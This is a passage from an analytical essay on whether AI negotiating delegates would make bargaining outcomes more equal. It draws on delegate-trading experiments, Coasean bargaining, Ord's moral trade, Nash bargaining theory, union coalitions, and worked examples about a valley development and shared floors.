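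People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. Someone who doesn't know she is getting bad deals has no reason to change delegates, so competition might not close the gap.

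Telling a delegate to bargain hard had no clear effect. Buyers who gave this instruction didn't pay less, and sellers who gave it weren't significantly more likely to sell. Those sellers' goods sold for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the difference fell to about $1 and was not statistically significant. The price sellers named may therefore have mattered more than the tone they requested, though sellers with better goods may have asked for more. Anthropic didn't assign the aggressive instructions at random, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

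In the experiment, volunteers from one AI company traded with colleagues for small sums, so it is weak evidence about how a worker whose rent depends on the result would fare. They also traded goods, which usually have a market price that a delegate can look up, while someone bargaining over how quiet her street should be has no such price to consult. Even with goods, short interviews missed relevant facts, and one delegate bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

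### When people write their own instructions

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra gave people much more control over their delegates. Each participant wrote two "strategic playbooks" for an AI model negotiating the price of a used Toyota Camry, one for the buyer's side and one for the seller's. Without a deal, the seller would get $18,000 from a trade-in and the buyer would pay a dealer $22,000, so the two sides had a surplus of $4,000 to divide. Participants earned more if their delegates won more of this surplus, and they could test their instructions as often as they liked.

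Everyone had the same outside options and the same goal, so unequal results could come only from how the delegates divided the surplus or from a failure to agree. The results varied at least as much as they did among people who negotiated the same sale themselves. If AI delegates made people equally good at bargaining, prices should have clustered together.

The identity of the people behind the delegates accounted for 73 percent of this variation, according to Bronevetsky (2026), who hosted a talk by Imas and published notes on it. The wording of the instructions accounted for 63 percent, and measured traits such as demographics and negotiating experience for 17 percent. These figures overlap, because a person's traits also affect what she writes. Imas and colleagues call the skill of instructing an AI model well "machine fluency".

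*Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by the company eLLMo, reports that the variance was 16.5 percent higher with delegates, so the standard deviation was only about 8 percent higher. eLLMo uses the study to promote the simulated customers it sells. Even splits made up about 35 percent of deals between people and 14 percent of deals between delegates. The custom of splitting evenly may therefore narrow the spread when people bargain in person, and a delegate won't necessarily follow it. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) also found that people made concessions out of fairness, while AI models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers.

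The delegates had no information about the participants' sex, but it still helped to predict their results, sometimes in the opposite direction from human bargaining. eLLMo reports that women did worse than men when they sold the car themselves, but their delegates did better than men's. Delegation can thus leave the spread as wide as before while changing who does best.

Imas and colleagues report that better models made little difference, whereas in Project Deal the model mattered more than the instructions. One possible reason is that Anthropic turned everyone's interview into instructions, which would have hidden differences in how well people write them. A market with hundreds of items also gave Opus more chances to outperform a weaker model than a negotiation over one car would have. But no study has tested these explanations, and the models compared may have differed more in one experiment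 than in the other.

### Would cheap delegates make bargaining more equal?

The hopeful view draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that personal AI advocates could make it cheap. He imagines a delivery truck paying a family whose child has asthma for permission to drive past, or taking another route if the fee is too high. People who now have no say because organising costs too much could bargain for themselves or form coalitions.

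The economics of software supports part of this view. Excellent human negotiators are scarce and expensive, but Shahidi and colleagues point out that anyone can copy an AI agent at almost no cost. If extra computing power also brings diminishing gains, a cheap delegate may do nearly as well as an expensive one. Bronevetsky's notes also suggest that training models to negotiate would make the wording of people's instructions matter less.

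Deals can still be unequal when bargaining is easy. Suppose a truck saves 5 dollars by using a street. A well-off resident won't accept less than 4 dollars for the fumes, while a poorer one would accept 2 because they need the money. If identical delegates split the gains evenly, the first resident gets 4.50 and the second gets 3.50 for the same fumes. Krier partly allows for this by proposing that communities settle some questions by voting, with equal votes for everyone regardless of wealth.

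The other side may also have better delegates, or more of them. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) argues that a person or firm with many good agents could have a large advantage over someone with one weak agent, and that people with identical agents may still get different results. MIT Sloan (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers. If better performance requires more computing power, large employers can afford to spend more on each negotiation.

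*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two possible remedies: a basic delegate for everyone, and a system that lets delegates deal only with others of similar ability. The second would be hard to apply to jobs, because a machinist may have only one plant nearby, however capable its delegate is.

Delegates could also lead people to bargain over more things. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that automation lets firms negotiate with suppliers they previously lacked the resources to deal with individually. If employers did the same with low-paid staff, workers who now take a posted wage would start to earn different amounts for the same job. Pay could then become less equal overall even if delegates made each negotiation fairer.

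The equalising argument is therefore most convincing for people who don't ask for more or don't know the going rate, and much weaker for people with poor alternatives. The internet's history is another reason for caution. Shahidi and colleagues note that price differences largely persisted online, although many economists had expected easier search to eliminate them.

### An experiment that could settle it

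Researchers could test both views by varying outside options as well as delegates. They could recruit people to bargain over a wage for work worth 30 dollars an hour, and randomly give half of them an outside option of 20 dollars and the other half 24. Some people would negotiate for themselves. Others would get a delegate that uses a strong or a weak model, and would either write its instructions themselves or answer a standard interview.

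If delegates equalise bargaining and split the surplus evenly, wages should cluster around 25 dollars in one group and 27 in the other, so the 2-dollar gap between the groups would remain. If delegates instead pass on differences between people, wages within each group should vary as much as they do among people who negotiate for themselves. Comparing the models and the two kinds of instructions would also help explain why Project Deal and the car experiment produced different results.

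Researchers should first test every delegate against an employer that follows the same fixed rules, so that a lucky match doesn't look like skill. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) uses a similar method, in which the other side's concessions depend on what the delegate reveals. This lets researchers measure how much a person loses when the delegate discloses their minimum price. In a later round, employers should have their own delegates and choose their opening offers, since real employers would adapt. The results should also include people who fail to reach a deal, counted at the value of their outside option, because leaving them out could make outcomes look more equal than they are.

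A version about values would need participants to bargain over something they disagree about, such as the rules for a shared office. They would then differ in their goals as well as their skills, and Bronevetsky's notes suggest that this could make results vary much more.

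## Whether a shared delegate would narrow outcomes over values

A union can make its members more equal partly because they all want the same thing, more money. People who share one delegate to bargain over values may want different things, or care about the same thing to very different degrees. No labour study covers that case, so any conclusion about values drawn from wage bargaining is an inference.

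### Trade between moral views

People can bargain over values much as they trade goods. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) calls an exchange a moral trade if people can make it only because their moral views differ. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Victoria agrees to donate 1 percent of her income to Paul's cause if he stops eating meat. Each gives up something small and gets more of what they think is important.

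Even people with opposing values can trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity, so their donations would roughly cancel out. Both would rather the combined $2,000 went to Oxfam, so they agree to send it there.

The default is what happens without a trade, and it plays the same role as a worker's outside option. Ord calls the improvement over the default, as each person judges it, the moral surplus. How the two people share it depends on how they negotiate, and they may lose some of it by negotiating badly. The machinist's wage is settled in a similar way, but she and her employer both measure their gains in dollars, while Victoria measures hers in reduced animal suffering and Paul measures his in reduced poverty.

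*Convergence and Compromise*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that superintelligent delegates could find many more such deals, because they would have plenty of time to search and could write contracts that nobody could break. This is speculation about systems far more capable than those that haggled over second-hand goods in Project Deal.

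Ord's traders negotiate for themselves. If they shared a delegate with other people, the labour evidence suggests that outcomes would be more equal only under the conditions that let unions narrow pay. Those conditions are that members' gains come in a common unit, the union can write a rule for each job, enough members vote for equal terms, the employer has a surplus to share, and members who could do better alone find it hard to leave.

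### Equal terms that widen the gap

In an invented example, Lena, Omar and Ruth live in a valley where a company wants to build. If each bargained alone, they would get benefits worth 20, 40 and 60 to them, respectively. A shared delegate could win either 45 each in money or a single common term, 45 units of protected wilderness. Lena values each unit at 1, Omar at 0.6 and Ruth at 0.1.

| | Lena | Omar | Ruth | Standard deviation divided by mean |
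|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each bargains alone | 20 | 40 | 60 | 0.41 |
| Shared delegate wins money | 45 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Shared delegate wins wilderness | 45 | 27 | 4.5 | 0.65 |

With money, Lena gains 25, Omar gains 5 and Ruth loses 15, much as a standard rate would affect workers on low, middle and high pay. With wilderness, the terms are just as equal, but the best-off member gets ten times as much as the worst-off, compared with three times if everyone had bargained alone.

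Most of that increase comes from the fall in the average from 40 to 25.5, since the standard deviation barely changes, from 16.3 to 16.6. The variance of logs would rise from 0.21 to 0.97, because it is very sensitive to low figures like Ruth's 4.5.

Lena, the weakest bargainer, still gains 25, but only because she is the one who loves wilderness. If Lena valued it at 0.1 and Ruth at 1, the outcomes would be 4.5, 27 and 45. Relative inequality would again be 0.65, but Lena would lose most of the little she could get alone. A standard rate helps low-paid workers because they value a dollar at least as much as anyone else does. There is no similar reason to expect weak bargainers to care most about whatever a shared delegate wins.

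A good delegate that knew all this would probably turn the wilderness deal down, since it is worth 76.5 in total and the members could get 120 on their own. But a delegate can't always choose what to bargain over. If the company offers a reserve or nothing, the members get the same reserve whatever they think of it. The example shows only that equal terms can widen the spread, not how often they do.

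### Comparing one person's satisfaction with another's

All the inequality figures assume that a point of satisfaction means the same for Lena as for Ruth. Suppose Ruth feels everything ten times as strongly as the example assumed. Her preferences between options don't change, but bargaining alone now yields 20, 40 and 600, and the wilderness deal yields 45, 27 and 45. The deal, which widened the gap under the original assumption, now reduces relative inequality from 1.22 to 0.22. Ruth would make the same choices in either case, so her choices can't show which assumption is right.

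Delegates can reach a deal without settling this. Applied to the three residents, the Nash solution picks the option with the largest product of gains over the default:

$$(u_L-d_L)\,(u_O-d_O)\,(u_R-d_R).$$

Here u is what Lena, Omar or Ruth gets from an option, and d is what that person gets from the default. Multiplying Ruth's figures by ten multiplies the product by ten for every option, so the same option still wins. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which applies bargaining theory to cooperation between agents, lists this indifference to scale as one of the axioms that together single out the Nash solution. The others require that nobody could gain without someone else losing, that swapping the parties' names makes no difference, and that any subgroup would reach the same result if it renegotiated while everyone else's outcome stayed fixed.

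So a delegate could strike a deal that is reasonable by the standards of bargaining theory, and an economist still couldn't say whether it had made the members more equal. Ord runs into the same problem when he asks how large the gains from moral trade might be. Even if the gain for every moral view could be expressed as a percentage, he sees no clear way to weight the percentages, and people who hold many of these views would reject putting any number on moral improvement.

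Researchers could partly solve this problem by scoring each member from 0 for the default to 100 for her best possible outcome, but then someone with mild preferences counts as much as someone with desperate ones. They could instead ask what each member would pay, but a poorer resident may accept less money for the same harm, as in the earlier truck example. Either scale would let them calculate a spread, though they would have to defend their choice of scale on moral grounds, which nobody has to do when comparing two wages in dollars.

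### Rules for people who want different things

For some values, a shared delegate could write rules that are as easy to check as a standard rate. It might win quiet hours from 10 at night to 6 in the morning for every home on a street, and any resident could tell whether the company was keeping to them. But a nurse who works nights and sleeps during the day would get almost nothing from that rule, so applying it equally to every home would still leave the residents unequally satisfied.

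Collective agreements can also include terms that matter more to some members than to others. From 2015, Brazil's largest union federation made women's priorities central to its bargaining. *Collective Bargaining for Women* (Corradini, Lagos and Sharma, 2023) compared workplaces whose unions belonged to the federation with other workplaces, before and after the change. The federation's agreements gained more of the benefits women wanted, and employers provided them in practice. The paper's abstract reports no evidence that wages, employment or profits fell in return.

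Corradini and her co-authors also used women's behaviour, rather than satisfaction scores, to judge whether they valued the new terms. Women queued for jobs at these workplaces and were less likely to leave them. Researchers could look for similar behaviour among people who share a delegate, such as whether they keep using it. That would show whether a group of members was better off than before, but not whether its satisfaction had moved closer to everyone else's.

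Some of what people value can't vary from member to member. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses the term "moral public good" for something many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. If factory farming ends, it ends for everyone who cared about it, including those who did nothing. Personal delegates couldn't win different amounts of the good for different people, so individual and collective bargaining can differ only in who pays for it and how much of it there is.

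Suppose the three residents have to buy the reserve themselves for 120 dollars, and it is worth 100 dollars to Lena, 60 to Omar and 10 to Ruth. Nobody would buy it alone, although together they value it at 170 dollars. A shared delegate could collect the money in two ways.

| | Lena | Omar | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net gain if each pays 40 dollars | +60 | +20 | −30 |
| Net gain if each pays in proportion to its value | +29 | +18 | +3 |

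Equal payments pass a vote by two to one and leave Ruth worse off. Proportional payments benefit everyone, but they give people a reason to lie. If Omar claims the reserve is worth only 20 dollars to him, he pays about 18 dollars instead of 42, and the purchase still goes ahead. If Lena also understates how much she values the reserve, the purchase fails.

Forethought had hoped that voluntary contracts could solve this free-rider problem but now doubts it. One person can block a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs. If 90 percent is enough, each person may hope to be among the other 10 percent. Even delegates that could read people's values perfectly might not help, because someone could deliberately stop caring about the good to avoid paying for it. Forethought therefore tentatively prefers governments that can tax, though it acknowledges that a minority may then, like Ruth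 under equal payments, pay for things it doesn't care about while its own causes go unfunded.

### What the members would vote for

In the valley example, Omar, the median member, gets the average, 40, when he bargains alone, so splitting the same total equally would leave him no better off. The vote for equal shares passes because the delegate wins a larger total, which gives each member 45 in money. Lena and Omar vote for it, and Ruth votes against. If the delegate proposes wilderness instead, only Lena votes for it. For wages, an economist can predict the vote from the pay scale, but here the result depends on how many members care about what is offered.

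Forethought warns in *Convergence and Compromise* that majority rule could also lead to bans on activities that most people don't especially value but a minority values greatly. Votes don't reflect how strongly people feel, so two members with a mild preference can outvote a third with a strong one. Moral trade at least lets the third member offer the other two something in return for giving way.

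A group that requires a larger majority to ratify a deal can get more in total and share it more equally. Sethi and Yoo (2024) found this in *Group bargaining*, which models two groups dividing a fixed surplus, where each group has to ratify the deal. The University of Utah's *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining* explains why with an imaginary treaty between the United States and Canada. If half the senators plus one could approve it, Canada would need to please only 26 of the 50 states. Under a two-thirds rule it would need to please 34, so it would have less room to play the states off against each other.

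In the same model, when a group lets a small committee of its members negotiate for it, the other members accept less because they know they can't propose anything better. The group's total falls and inequality within it rises, with smaller committees producing greater inequality. One example, from the University of Utah, is a 1944 treaty with Mexico. The United States gained water from the Rio Grande, which only Texas could use, and gave up water from the Colorado River, which went mostly to Californian farmers. The senator who chaired the committee in charge was from Texas. The treaty still needed 64 of 96 votes in the Senate, which limited how far the deal could favour one state.

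An AI delegate has no personal financial stake in the deal, so this result applies to it only if a few members write its instructions. This could happen unintentionally, for instance if most members never answer the delegate's questions. Requiring two-thirds of members to approve the final deal would be an easy safeguard, but it might not make outcomes more equal. In models where members contribute different amounts to the surplus, requiring unanimity can lead to less equal outcomes than majority rule does. In all these models, members also divide something that they all measure in the same unit.

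### Where a surplus would come from

A union bargains with an employer who earns money from its members' work, but a group that bargains over values may face only other people with values of their own. The surplus then depends on how compatible the two sides' aims are.

One possible source of surplus is what Forethought calls hybrid goods, which satisfy two views at once. People who care only about happiness and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to build a society with plenty of both. Groups with similar concerns can have less to trade. Two people who each think worship matters most but worship different gods can't combine their aims, though either could make a deal with someone who cares mostly about the environment.

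The gains are also limited if each side wants one specific thing and values the thousandth unit as much as the first. If two such groups control equal resources, a perfect hybrid good can at most double what each gets. Forethought sees more potential in a large group whose members share a minor concern. Suppose a million people each value a private project a thousand times as much as some shared good. If they all switch their spending to the shared good, each gets a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much, so everyone is a thousand times better off. Nobody ends up in Ruth's position in this example because everyone values the shared good equally.

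Even where there is a surplus, bargaining jointly can reduce a group's share of it. Suppose Lena, Omar and Ruth have 90 dollars to divide, and nobody gets anything unless all three agree. If they bargain separately, with equal skill, they get 30 each. If Lena and Omar send a shared delegate who counts as one party, the delegate and Ruth get 45 each, leaving Lena and Omar with 22.50 each. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, treat a coalition as a single player whose preferences combine its members' own, which is close to what a shared delegate would be. They find that forming a coalition doesn't benefit its members in this kind of situation.

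The loss arises because two bargainers become one. Vidal-Puga (2012), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, shows that the loss disappears in convex games, where a newcomer adds at least as much to a large group as to a smaller one within it, if members keep their own chances to make proposals after joining together. A shared delegate for two people might therefore ask for two chances to make proposals.

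Workers usually gain from bargaining together in a union because the employer could otherwise bargain with each of them separately and do without any one of them. Chae and Heidhues, in *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, find that merging can also strengthen cable companies from two separate markets when they negotiate with broadcasters. Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, find that two groups of workers who face one firm form a joint union if the firm can use one group in place of the other, and separate unions if it needs both.

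In a simple version of this for the valley, the company gains 100 dollars from a road that could cross either Lena's land or Omar's. If they bargain separately, they compete for the road and the company can pay very little. If they share a delegate who splits the gain evenly with the company, they get 25 dollars each. But if the road has to cross both properties, each of the three parties can block it. Splitting the gain evenly among the bargainers then gives Lena and Omar 33 dollars each if they bargain separately and 25 each if they share a delegate.

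Many decisions about values need wide consent, like the second road. For these, a shared delegate could treat its members equally but win less for each of them. Its bargaining strength would be closer to a union's when the other side can choose whose consent to obtain.

Strong values can also make people vulnerable to threats. Forethought describes a person who threatens to mistreat animals to extract concessions from someone who cares about them. Such a threat can extract more from a victim who cares more. Coordination might make it easier to threaten a whole group with something all its members dislike. An employer who carries out a threat to lock out union members also loses money, but someone indifferent to animals may lose little by mistreating them.

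### Members who leave and people outside the deal

Ruth could get 60 by bargaining alone, so she has a reason to leave a shared delegate that wins her 45 in money. Most workers can leave a collective agreement only by changing jobs or being promoted out of it, but leaving a shared delegate might take a minute if a personal one is available. The strongest bargainers could leave first, and the rest would lose whatever bargaining strength those members had added.

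Leaving the shared delegate helps less when the outcome is a rule for everybody. If the delegate wins a ban on building, the ban applies to Ruth even if she never used the delegate. She can hire her own delegate to argue against it, much as Swedish graduates formed separate unions, but she can't get a private exemption, because the land next door stays wild for everyone.

Ord points out that a moral trade makes the world better only in the view of those who take part, and others could think it makes the world worse. He thinks this harm is unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views trade. He also notes that offers to trade can have bad side effects. For example, someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start eating it in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop.

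In *The Impact of Unions on Non-union Wage Setting*, Green, Sand and colleagues (2024) model two ways unions can affect pay elsewhere. One is the threat effect, and the other is that non-union workers can point to union jobs as part of their outside option. The second has a fairly direct equivalent in bargaining over values. If the valley wins a reserve, the next valley can ask for one and threaten to join the same delegate if the company refuses. But the company might build in the next valley instead, which would leave the neighbours worse off.

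The table gives a judgement on each labour finding. "Conditional" means that it could carry over if the stated condition holds.

| Labour finding | Would it apply to values? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Conditional | Equal terms narrow satisfaction only if members value them about equally, and checking this requires a scale for comparing people. |
| A floor for weak bargainers | Conditional | It helps only if the weakest bargainers value what the floor guarantees. |
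| Smaller gains at the top | Unsupported | The biggest losers are those who care least about the common term, and they need not be the strongest bargainers. |
| Exit by the strong | Likely to carry over | Anyone who expects more alone has a reason to leave, whatever the bargain is about. It matters less when one rule binds everyone. |
| Effects on outsiders | Likely to carry over, in an unknown direction | Non-members may share the benefits, copy the deal or bear its costs, and may judge all of these differently. |

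### A joint floor with personal bargaining above it

A group could use both a shared delegate and personal ones. The shared delegate could secure a minimum for every member, much as an industry agreement sets a wage floor, and the personal delegates could then bargain for anything above it.

In the valley, a floor of 30 in money would raise the lowest outcome from 20 to 30 and leave the others at 40 and 60, if the company pays the extra 10. Relative inequality would fall from 0.41 to 0.29. Equal shares would reduce it further, but under the floor Ruth loses nothing and has no reason to leave. The company may try to recover the 10 by offering Omar and Ruth less, just as higher wage floors can shrink the cushion of pay above them.

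One objection is that a floor helps only if members agree on what counts as a minimum. A floor of 30 units of wilderness is worth 30 to Lena if she values each unit at 1, which is more than the 20 she could get alone. If she values each unit at 0.1, the floor is worth only 3 to her, and she is better off alone. Members would have to negotiate over their values to decide what the floor should contain, and a confident member may win that negotiation too.

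The objection is weaker for some values than for others. Someone who wants a quiet room to pray in needs one room, and a second adds little. Forethought argues in *Convergence and Compromise* that a small amount of resources can almost fully satisfy views like this, so accommodating them would take a very small share of the resources in a future where resources are vast. Members who disagree about nearly everything might accept a floor that guarantees each of them that small amount. But a member who wants as much wilderness as possible has no natural minimum, so any floor set for her is arbitrary, and she has a strong reason to ask for a high one.

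Members could instead agree only on a procedure. Each might choose one thing, up to a fixed cost, that the others can't vote away. The night nurse would choose quiet afternoons and her neighbour quiet nights. Or the delegate could win an equal budget for each member, which would give everyone the same means but not necessarily the same satisfaction. Individual budgets work badly for public goods, though, because Lena still can't afford a reserve alone.

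A more modest floor would guarantee that nobody ends up worse off than under the default. Ord's traders already have this protection, since either can refuse a deal. The floor would stop a majority from imposing the wilderness deal on Ruth, but it would protect both her 60 and Lena's 20, so it would not by itself narrow the gap between them.

A floor may be easier to agree on early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* considers deals that people would accept only while they share uncertainty about the future. For example, people who tolerate risk well could insure the wealth of more cautious people before advanced AI changes who is rich. Agell and Lommerud's recruits likewise accept a standard rate because they don't yet know how productive they will be.

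That reasoning applies only partly to values. Members may not know who will have the best delegate or the strongest outside option, so they have reason to insure against being the weak one. But they can't insure each other against differences in values that they already know about, such as when a vegetarian wants protection for animals and her neighbour doesn't. An early deal could also bind people to a minimum they later think is wrong, because they would have to agree to it before they had seriously reflected on their values.
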